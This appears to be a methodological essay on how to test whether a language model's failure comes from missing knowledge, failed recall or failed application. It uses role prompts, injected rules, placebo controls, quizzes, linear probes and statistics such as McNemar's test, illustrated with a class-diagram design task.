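But the role's expertise again seems to have little to do with the score. GPT-4o-mini's best expert for algebra was a literacy specialist, and the mathematician was the only one of the eight that never beat the better comparison prompt. As a politician the model scored 79.5%, slightly above its score as a literacy specialist, and even as an "amateur" it did better than with no role. Poet roles scored badly, but perhaps not because the models did the algebra wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% as a poet, so far below guessing that the script probably found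 no usable answer in most of its replies.

### What a tester can infer from a role

If a role prompt alone reliably improves a model's answers, that is still evidence against missing knowledge. If the role makes the model write out its working and the working leads to the right answer, the model could already solve the problem. If the role only changed the layout, the default answers may already have been right. The role did not bring out an expert's knowledge in either case, and a tester who assumes it did will misdiagnose the original failure. Comparing the expert role with an irrelevant role, and with a plain request for working in the same answer format, helps avoid this mistake.

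The absence of a gain is much weaker evidence. Suppose that a role brings out unused knowledge one time in ten. If the knowledge is missing, the role never helps. If the knowledge is present but unused, the role still fails nine times in ten. A tester who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw no gain, should put the probability of missing knowledge at:

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

The figure of one in ten is an assumption, but the results on factual questions give little reason to choose a much higher one. Average accuracy is also a poor way to detect recall failures. A role can recover an answer only if the model has stored it but misses it by default, and none of these experiments identified such questions beforehand. Refusals and new mistakes could easily offset a few recovered answers in the average.

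### Roles in design work

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a single correct answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose such tasks because they are easy to score. A class diagram is closer to an open-ended answer, since the model must decide how much structure to include. A role could influence that decision by suggesting how ambitious a design the reader expects. Roles may therefore matter more in design than in quizzes, but there is little direct evidence. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of roles in code generation, describes their effects as mixed and task-dependent, and notes gaps in the software engineering research.

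The closest test of quality is *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024), which measured the complexity of short pieces of code and counted "code smells", signs of poor structure. Telling the model to act as a developer "who follows best coding practices" slightly improved quality but made the code slightly less likely to be correct. That role is close to a rule because it names the standard the code should meet. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) also varied the role in coding tasks and found a clear change in style but no general gain in quality.

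A model's code for a single function is little evidence of whether it will notice what inpatients and outpatients have in common. Xiao, Liu and colleagues included some questions for a software architect, but their published example is about the difference between two kinds of architecture and doesn't call for a design. Iftikhar and Rausch combined their role with rules, and Nguyen and colleagues combined theirs with detailed steps and an example, so neither experiment shows whether the words "senior software architect" alone would lead a model to produce a Patient class.

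## Testing directly whether the knowledge is there

Even a clean experiment with prompts can't show whether an injected rule supplied the principle of abstraction or only elicited what the model had already learned. A tester can find out more by asking the model, in a separate conversation without the rule, what to do when two classes share features. If it answers well, the rule can't have been its only source of the principle.

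A tester can check directly whether a model has the knowledge by asking it to reproduce a fact in a familiar context, asking it to state or recognise a principle, or looking for the information in its internal activity. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used the first kind of test to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training text. For example, one fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

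Two tasks tested whether a model had stored each fact. In one, the model received the opening of the article up to the bassist's name and had to continue it. In the other, it received the same opening with a question at the end. Four more questions came without the article. Two asked for the bassist, once in the article's wording and once in everyday wording, and two went in the reverse direction, from the bassist to the band. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is:

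g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article's opening.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions without it.

They turned off "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) when measuring encoding, so that a model couldn't pass by working the answer out. They measured knowing both with and without thinking. The table shows the share of all facts in each group for five of the models.

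| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The last three columns divide the encoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%). Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but could not recall many of the added facts.

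In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, which could only be prompted to reason step by step, showed smaller gains. With Gemma 3, the reasoning even made correct answers less consistent.

Models had the most trouble recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. Abstraction is a textbook principle, so it should be more like a popular fact than an obscure one.

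### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions, so some gap would appear even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each task or question on 90% of facts, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, which is close to the real figures for the best models. Questions about the same fact are not independent, but the calculation shows that the gap proves little by itself.

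GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It answered all four correctly for about 65%. The direct questions ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks, and counting only those removes about half of the gap.

The remaining 17-point gap is still between a measure that requires one success out of two and one that requires two out of two. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, which suggests that requiring success in both wordings lowered the score only slightly. However, they compared overall success rates, which would match if some facts failed only in the first wording and as many others failed only in the second. The stricter requirement would still lower the score in that case.

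The article's opening may also have helped models guess. The researchers excluded answers that seemed easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14% of facts, so the openings did not make the answers obvious. A larger model could still guess better from the same text.

The effect of thinking is better evidence of a recall problem because it doesn't depend on comparing the two definitions. GPT-5 answered the same four questions under the same strict standard, and it knew about 22% of the facts only when it could think first. This count ignores the facts it knew only without thinking. The prompt didn't supply the answers. The model may have retrieved them or inferred them from related facts, for example by recalling which clubs hosted new bands in Manchester to work out where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues think retrieval is more likely, since the facts require no chain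 of reasoning. In either case, the model's wrong answers without thinking did not show that it lacked the information it needed.

Results from multiple-choice questions support the same conclusion. Models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they picked it from four options. They could recognise a connection they failed to retrieve. A design task may cause similar difficulty, because a textbook goes from the principle to an example, while a designer has to start with the hospital and find the principle. This is only an analogy, since a design principle is not a link between two names.

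### Stating a principle and using it

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a principle is to ask for a definition. The model's self-written rules provide much the same evidence, since they show what it can put into words. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how far a correct definition can be trusted as evidence of this knowledge.

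Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, to write an example under given conditions, and to edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

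The models failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. When judging examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it did not rhyme.

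Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their formal definition, an interpretation of a concept labels every possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but not everywhere.

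The definition explains why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so a few questions can expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, the same questions may not expose their mistakes.

That argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. It also points out that the researchers tested no people for comparison. Both criticisms are fair. The models' failure rates are informative without a human baseline, but the claim that no person would fail this way is not well supported.

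The researchers doubled only the rate for judging examples. The post also says that the doubling inflates the results and halves all the figures to correct for it, so its figure of 20% for writing and editing is too low.

Some of the counted failures may not be failures to apply a concept. The psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the posts, but whether a post shows a particular bias is often debatable. A model might also understand slant rhyme but misjudge how a word sounds, which is closer to an execution failure.

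Another test avoids the problem of debatable labels. The researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. Across all models, the second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time. The rate was almost a third for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 2% or less for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

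A model can be consistent and still wrong, though, if it misapplies a concept the same way every time. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, a model without long reasoning, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 failed 36%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write, answer and grade their own questions, starting from standard exam questions the models had already answered correctly. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. They call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But they also asked the models to write slightly wrong answers and then grade them. If a model accidentally wrote a correct answer and graded it as correct, it would count as misunderstanding the concept, when it had only failed to make a mistake on request.

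### Newer models

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap between explaining and doing to the architecture of language models. It argues that models develop separate internal pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out, so a model can explain how to compare two decimal numbers and then compare them wrongly. If so, better models should show the gap too, but results from 2026 are mixed.

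*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On the simplest type of task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Claude only 0.08 lower, but both had a large gap on code. The experiment ran with reasoning turned off, a setting that hurt recall considerably in the Wikipedia study.

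In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.5, had to work out an invented law of nature and make predictions from it. All 60 predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. In the typical error, the model named the invented law correctly but then calculated with ordinary physics. The study had only 15 trials, but a similar error could plausibly occur in design work, where a model that can state the principle of abstraction may still use the more familiar approach of turning each noun into a class.

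*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested small models on a game in which sellers compete through their choice of location. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of the five prompts, its descriptions and its actions were each right 25.9% of the time, and the paper's text says this closed the gap, but the table lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The equal rates and the 14.8% gap can both be correct if the table counts cases where the description was right and the action wrong, and equally many cases went the other way. Equal averages therefore don't show that a model acts on the strategy it describes, and a tester has to compare descriptions and actions case by case.

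### Finding a fault and fixing one

Charts are a closer comparison to software diagrams, because their makers also follow general design principles. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 57 of these principles on about 2,000 computer-generated charts. Each chart was a short piece of code, and a logic program identified every violation in it. The charts averaged more than six violations each.

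The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored an F1 of 0.678 for finding the violations from the code and 0.716 when it also received an image of the chart. Scores fell below 0.10 for some of the subtler principles. The prompts listed all the principles to look for and, according to the paper, gave the model an expert role. Because the model had the list, neither missing knowledge nor failed recall explains the missed violations well.

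The researchers then named one violated principle per chart and asked for a corrected version with as few changes as possible. Gemini fixed the named violation in 94.3% of 1,827 charts. The researchers conclude that the models are better at correcting violations than at detecting them.

The two tasks are not equally hard, however. The model had to check a whole chart against 57 principles to find the violations, and false alarms lowered its score. In the correction task, the request named the violation, and the model could sometimes satisfy the principle just by deleting the offending element. Gemini's corrections removed about 28% of all violations, or nearly two per chart, although the request named only one. The comparison would be fairer if the model were asked whether the chart violates a single named principle.

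Still, the repairs show that the model could usually apply a principle once told which one mattered. The class diagram repair experiment had a similar result for inheritance.

Naming what to look for also matters outside design. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion. The models' ratings tracked people's, but when the models described abstract concepts freely, they did not draw on these dimensions as people do.

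### Reading the model's internal activity

A third kind of test doesn't rely on the model's answers at all. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a label from those numbers. For a hidden state x, the probe calculates:

score = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b are fitted to labelled examples, and the sign of the score determines whether the probe answers yes or no. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the label.

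Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to test whether models register what a request requires before they start to answer. They asked three yes-or-no questions about each request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a hotel booking does. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each.

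The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. The same models, given four examples and asked to classify the requests in words, got all three right for only 54% to 69%. Choo and colleagues describe the information as "structured but silent".

Much of that difference probably has nothing to do with hidden knowledge. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models saw only four. Simple classifiers trained on the same 1,600 examples, using the text of the requests and no hidden states, scored 83% to 86%. The best of them therefore accounts for 65% to 83% of the gap, depending on the model. Some labels also follow conventions that are easier to learn from many examples. For instance, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the person obviously means to book one.

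The probes picked up more than word patterns. They scored 58% to 62% on 220 requests with misleading wording, while the text classifiers scored 36% to 39%. One such request was a question about a report called "Current Stock" that already contained the answer.

Choo and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the models use this information when they choose or run tools. A probe can find a signal that doesn't affect the model's output. To show that a model uses the signal, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model's behavior changes. The models might also have classified the requests better with another prompt. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals might appear in an ordinary answer with the right context.

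A probe might show that a model represents what inpatients and outpatients have in common before it draws a flat class diagram. That would make it less likely that the model had missed the similarity, but would not show that it could use it to produce a good design. Probing also requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside testers don't have for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

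### Facts, principles and designs

Reliably giving a bassist's name shows nearly all of what a model could know about that fact, because there is only one right answer. Defining a principle shows much less, because the principle covers an unlimited number of cases beyond its definition. *Scaffolding the Strategist* connects this difference to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it.

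The hospital description doesn't mention abstraction, so the model must first identify it as relevant. It must then decide which features belong in the Patient class, move them there and remove the duplicates from the classes below. It must also decide whether the extra class is worth having. A model could define abstraction, recognise it in a finished diagram and add it to a diagram when asked, yet still fail at any of these steps.

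A model may also know of an option and have good reason not to use it. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None solved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar, but when asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. Unexplained coincidences usually make for weak endings, so leaving them out of the stories is hardly a failure. The evidence is limited, because one person labelled all the texts, and listing examples is not the same as writing a story around one.

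A correct definition of abstraction would therefore rule out only the possibility that the hospital diagram was flat because the model had never learned the principle.

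## Building a test that tells the causes apart

To identify the cause of a failure, a tester needs to know both whether the model can state the principle in a quiz and whether the same model's work improves when the prompt changes. The experiment below uses design tasks in which a good diagram includes a general class, such as Patient in the hospital task.

### The conditions

The model attempts every task under six prompts:

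| Condition | What the tester adds to the task |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing |
| Placebo | Text as long as the rules and laid out like them, but about an unrelated subject such as office supplies |
| Role only | "You are a senior software architect" |
| Rules only | An expert's general rules, such as "put features that several classes share into one general class" |
| Role and rules | Both the role and the expert's rules |
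| Self-written rules | Rules for good class diagrams that the model wrote in an earlier conversation, without seeing the task |

The quiz takes place in a separate conversation that contains no rules. The model has to explain the principle, pick the better of two diagrams, and say what to do when two classes share features. The examples should come from different subjects than the tasks, and each question should come in several wordings.

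Everything else has to stay the same, including the version of the model. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated tests of useless instructions in which the results without the instructions came from an older, slightly weaker version of the model. The instructions should have passed at most 5% of the time, but they passed 65% to 99% of the time, depending on the statistical method.

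Iftikhar and Rausch ran only two of these six conditions, the default prompt and the bundled role and rules.

### The differences to compute

In these formulas, each condition's name stands for its average score:

- Effect of extra text = placebo − default
- Effect of the rules' content = rules − placebo
- Effect of the role = role − default
- Effect of the model's own rules = self-written rules − placebo
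- Advantage of the expert's rules = rules − self-written rules
- Interaction = (role and rules) − role − rules + default

An unrelated role, such as "You are a poet", is a better control for a one-sentence role prompt than a page about office supplies, because random personas have sometimes performed well.

The interaction is the effect of the role when the rules are present, minus its effect when they are absent. If it is zero, the role adds the same amount either way. A negative value means that the rules and the role overlap, perhaps because both prompt the model to apply the same principle. A positive value means that each makes the other more useful. However, if the rules alone bring the score to 95%, the role can add at most 5 points, so a negative interaction may only reflect that ceiling.

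The interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. If the errors are independent and of similar size, a tester needs twice as many tasks to measure it with the same precision.

### Three invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented, as are the three models. Each model draws one diagram for each of 100 design tasks under every prompt. The table gives the percentage of diagrams with the right general class and the percentage of correct quiz answers.

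| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Placebo | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Role only | 25 | 6 | 12 |
| Rules only | 70 | 65 | 14 |
| Role and rules | 72 | 67 | 13 |
| Self-written rules | 62 | 8 | 12 |
| Quiz | 95 | 10 | 95 |

Model A has a recall failure. It passes the quiz, and its own rules add 50 points over the placebo, nearly as much as the 58 from the expert's rules. The role adds 15 points by itself but only 2 when the rules are already there, so the interaction is 72 − 25 − 70 + 10 = −13. This is expected if the role and the rules both work as reminders.

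Model B lacks the knowledge. The expert's rules add 59 points over the placebo, but the model can't write useful rules itself and fails the quiz. The role-play prompt has almost no effect, because the model has no stored principle for it to bring out.

Model C can explain the principle, but no prompt helps it much, which points to an application or execution failure. If the model still draws flat diagrams when the tester cuts the tasks down to three or four classes, an application failure is more likely. The tester can also ask a human designer to follow the rules, then score the result to check that the rules and the scoring match.

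The rules raise the scores of models A and B by 60 points each, so a tester who ran only the default prompt and the rules could not tell a model that already had the principle from one that learned it from the prompt.

An unclear request could also produce model A's results, since either set of rules would clarify it. To check, the tester can add a prompt that asks for an extensible design but names no principle. If this prompt produces most of the gain, the default request was probably unclear, although stating a purpose can also act as a reminder.

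| Result | Best-supported explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The placebo helps as much as the rules | Extra text or its layout | Whether the score depends on the form of the answer |
| The role helps more than an unrelated role | Knowledge the model already had | Whether the role only led to longer working or a clearer format |
| Both sets of rules help, and the model passes the quiz | Recall failure | Whether stating the purpose helps as much |
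| Only the expert's rules help, and the model fails the quiz | Missing knowledge | Whether the model passes with other wordings or with time to think |
| Only the expert's rules help, and the model passes the quiz | Poor self-written rules, or a scoring requirement found only in the expert's | What the model's own rules leave out |
| Nothing helps, and the model passes the quiz | Application or execution failure | Whether shorter tasks go better |
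| Nothing helps, and the model fails the quiz | Several faults at once, or rules the model can't follow | Whether a worked example helps |

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced model B's pattern with real models by making sure the knowledge was missing. They wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an arbitrary convention, such as an invented checksum, and tested four models on some or all of the conventions. Every model scored 0% both by default and with a placebo. With the right convention in the prompt, the scores rose to between 72% and 100%.

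On about 2,000 ordinary programming and data tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% by default, 83% with instructions found by keyword search, and 84% with the placebo, so the small loss seems to come mostly from the extra text. Real design tasks will seldom be as clear as either case, because a model may know part of a principle or know it only in some settings.

### Irrelevant instructions and wrong labels

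Early experiments on prompts showed that a tester can easily credit a text's content for an effect that has another cause. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They separated the two sentences with a proper instruction, a misleading one that described another task, an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes for too long, or nothing.

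The models learned from a few examples just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instruction, but they generally did far worse with no text between the sentences. A tester who compared only the instruction with no text would have concluded that the models benefited from understanding the instruction.

Webson and Pavlick saw this as evidence that models don't use instructions as people do. They had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions, but *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was wrong. People who saw an irrelevant remark usually judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, as the models did. When the instruction was misleading, people did the task it named, while most of the models still made the same judgment as before. GPT-4 behaved more like the people.

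There was a similar debate about examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 solved examples and replaced the correct answers, or labels, with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

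*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that the averages had hidden large differences between tasks. On one set of hate speech data, the model GPT-J was about 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. The paper proposes a ratio for the share of a gain that depends on correct labels:

share = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no examples)

A tester can adapt the ratio to rules by replacing the random labels with the placebo. For model A, the adapted ratio is (70 − 12) / (70 − 10), or 97%.

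Model size also affects the result. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers reversed every label, so that positive film reviews were labeled negative. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. So if wrong content makes no difference, the model may be unable to set aside its usual way of answering, and correct content could still affect another model's answers.

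*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models still could not learn reversed labels. About half of their answers matched the reversed label, which is what guessing would give. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the reversed one, but this isn't evidence, because the two labels are always opposites.

### Placebos and wrong rules

A good placebo can show that an apparent benefit of injected rules doesn't come from their content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a very small French language model seemed to gain 5 to 9 points on English tests when the prompt included rules for translating vocabulary. Part of the gain came from a change in the answer template. With the template held constant, the translation rules added 2.3 points, unrelated rules added 2.6 and empty statements added 1.6.

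Different placebos also have different effects. *The Quine Test* (2026) measured how closely ten models' answers matched their usual ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.979 without added text, 0.954 after a passage about ocean currents and 0.943 after one about everyday scenes. A tester should therefore use several placebos. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) credits the content of a text only if the real text beats every control, which is a sensible standard.

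The subject of the placebo matters most. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published set of instructions for news style on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. Their placebo contained general advice about news writing but none of the rules that the scoring checked. Claude passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice led the model to apply conventions it already knew. If so, the placebo acted as a reminder, and the improvement is evidence of a recall failure.

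A tester could deliberately include such a text as another condition, alongside a placebo on a different topic. The published rules did much better, with 11 passes out of 13. But that difference is ambiguous, because specific rules can both supply more knowledge and prompt the model more precisely to use what it already knows.

Injecting wrong rules tests whether the model uses the rules' content at all. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a model completed 23% of 30 tasks without added instructions, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones written for the same purpose. The useful instructions evidently helped because of their content. The 3-point loss from the harmful ones is only about one task.

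Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, swapped the names and contents of instructions for logic and mathematics problems. The effects followed the content more reliably than the name. After each answer, they also asked the models whether they had used the instructions. The replies did not show which answers the instructions had changed, so a tester has to compare the work itself.

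Even false rules can help. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote false shortcuts for testing prime numbers and dividing large ones, and told the models to trust them instead of calculating at length. Claude's pass rate fell by 31 points, while Nemotron's rose by 5.7, though the test could not confirm the gain. Nemotron ran out of room in 35% of its answers without the shortcuts, but in only 1% with them. The false rules seem to have reduced an execution failure by making the answers shorter. A tester who looked only at the scores might have thought that Nemotron had learned something from the rules.

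### A codebook in four parts

A factorial experiment on a prompt varies several of its parts and tests them in combination. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, ran one on codebooks, the manuals that tell human assistants how to sort texts into categories. They divided each codebook into four parts: the classification instructions, the background of the original experiment, the theory behind the categories, and worked examples.

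One codebook covered promises in an economic game. The other two covered strategic thinking in a voting game and in a set of coordination games. A player shows strategic thinking by reasoning about what others will do. The reference answers were the labels that two human assistants had agreed on, covering 493 to 1,494 messages per task.

Çelebi and Penczynski combined full or one-line instructions with four lengths of background and, for strategic thinking, four lengths of theory. They added the examples only to the shortest and longest of these prompts. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent and the interaction in percentage points.

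| Task | One-line instructions | Full text | One line plus examples | Full text plus examples | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 89.8 | 88.2 | −2.6 |
| Strategic thinking, voting | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 84.0 | −34.7 |
| Strategic thinking, coordination | 49.6 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 | −19.7 |

For the voting game, either the full text or the examples alone raised accuracy by more than 30 points, but using both did no better than using one. The interaction is strongly negative because the text and the examples carried much of the same information. A tester who added them one at a time would have found whichever came second almost useless.

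When the voting game's instructions were one line long, the theory alone helped. The background alone helped very little or did harm, but it became useful once the theory was there. With full instructions, the two larger models gained little from either, and the two smaller ones did best with little or no background.

With the full text, the role alone had no significant effect on any of the four models. A sentence naming the type of game raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games. Naming the game gives the model a clue about the subject, and a tester who put that clue in the same sentence as the role could easily credit the role with the gain.

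The researchers describe the strategic tasks as "learning-heavy" because they think the theory is rare in training text. The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The one-line prompt called for a level of strategic thinking from 0 to 3 without naming the theory that defined the levels. GPT 5.4 may have learned the theory but not connected it to the request, or may have learned the theory but not the codebook's way of handling unclear messages. A quiz on the theory would have helped separate these possibilities.

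On the voting game, extended reasoning didn't make up for the missing text. It lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points with the one-line prompt and made no significant difference with the full text. On the coordination games, it raised accuracy by 19.7 points with the one-line prompt, so at least some of the errors on those games did not come from missing knowledge.

### Repeated runs and null results

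Ten diagrams of the same hospital are repeats of one task. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) similarly counts each question text as one unit and treats reordered versions of it as repeats.

A standard formula shows how much the distinction can matter. If a tester has N results, with m from each task, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same task, the results carry as much information as this many independent ones:

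N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the class-diagram experiment, each model drew 60 diagrams under each prompt, 30 for each of two tasks. If we assume ρ is 0.5, those 60 diagrams would provide as much information as 60 / 15.5, or about four, independent diagrams.

Complete failure also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the failures:

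p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper bound is about 26% with no successes in 10 runs, and about 10% with none in 30. A model that draws the right diagram a quarter of the time could therefore plausibly fail ten times in a row. If the runs are nearly identical, the real bound is higher.

These bounds apply only to the task and prompt that the tester used. To generalize to other tasks, the tester has to set n to the number of tasks. Only one task in the class-diagram experiment called for the Observer pattern. Even if that task had been chosen at random from all suitable ones, n would be 1 and the bound would be 95%, however many diagrams the models drew for it.

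Comparisons between prompts need similar care, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of classifications changed between runs of an identical prompt, so they used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that are right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Suppose the rules fix 12 diagrams and spoil 2. If the rules made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A split of 45 against 35 has the same net gain of 10 but could easily be chance.

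A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that the effect is zero. Model C scored 14 with the rules and 11 with the placebo. If we treat the two sets of diagrams as independent, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −6 to +12 points, so the rules may have done nothing or may have doubled the score. Webson and Pavlick made the same distinction and based their conclusion on how small the differences were, not on the lack of significance.

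A tester who wants to argue that rules have no useful effect should decide beforehand what gain would matter, then check whether the interval for the difference excludes it. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents passed 67.5% of runs with instructions on data science and 66.9% with equally long advice about office supplies. The interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to +3.4 points. That is good evidence against a gain of 10 points, but a gain of 2 remains possible.

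The tester should also fix the number of tasks in advance, or use a method designed for repeated checks. When Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a tester who ran an ordinary significance test after every task and stopped at the first significant result, useless instructions passed up to 34.5% of the time. They estimate that confirming the benefit of a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench would take about 56 tasks, each done with and without the skill. This estimate is rough because they treated results from different models as if they came from different tasks.

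### Paraphrases, blind scoring and leaked answers

Each task and each set of rules should come in several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. The rewording must not change the content. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) listed the essential content of each set of instructions and checked every rewritten version against the list.

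Çelebi and Penczynski translated their prompts into Turkish or German and back. When the prompts had no worked examples, this changed accuracy by less than one point for every model. They suggest that stable results across wordings are a sign that a prompt contains enough detail. But results can also be stable because a model fails constantly, as with GPT-4o-mini's default zeros in the class-diagram experiment.

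Scorers should not know which prompt produced each diagram. Someone who expects the rules to help may give a doubtful Patient class half a mark when it comes from the rules and none when it comes from the default prompt. Removing the labels and shuffling the diagrams is easy, but the prompt can leave traces, such as the minus signs that mark private data. Converting every diagram to one layout removes some of these traces, and a scorer who checks only for general classes doesn't need to see the minus signs.

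At least two people should score each diagram, because judgments of this kind vary. In the data on promises, the two assistants' agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.7 usually counts as substantial. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages that both assistants classified the same way. This makes the reference answers more reliable but removes the hard cases. In a design experiment, it could remove the tasks where competent designers disagree about whether a general class is worth having.

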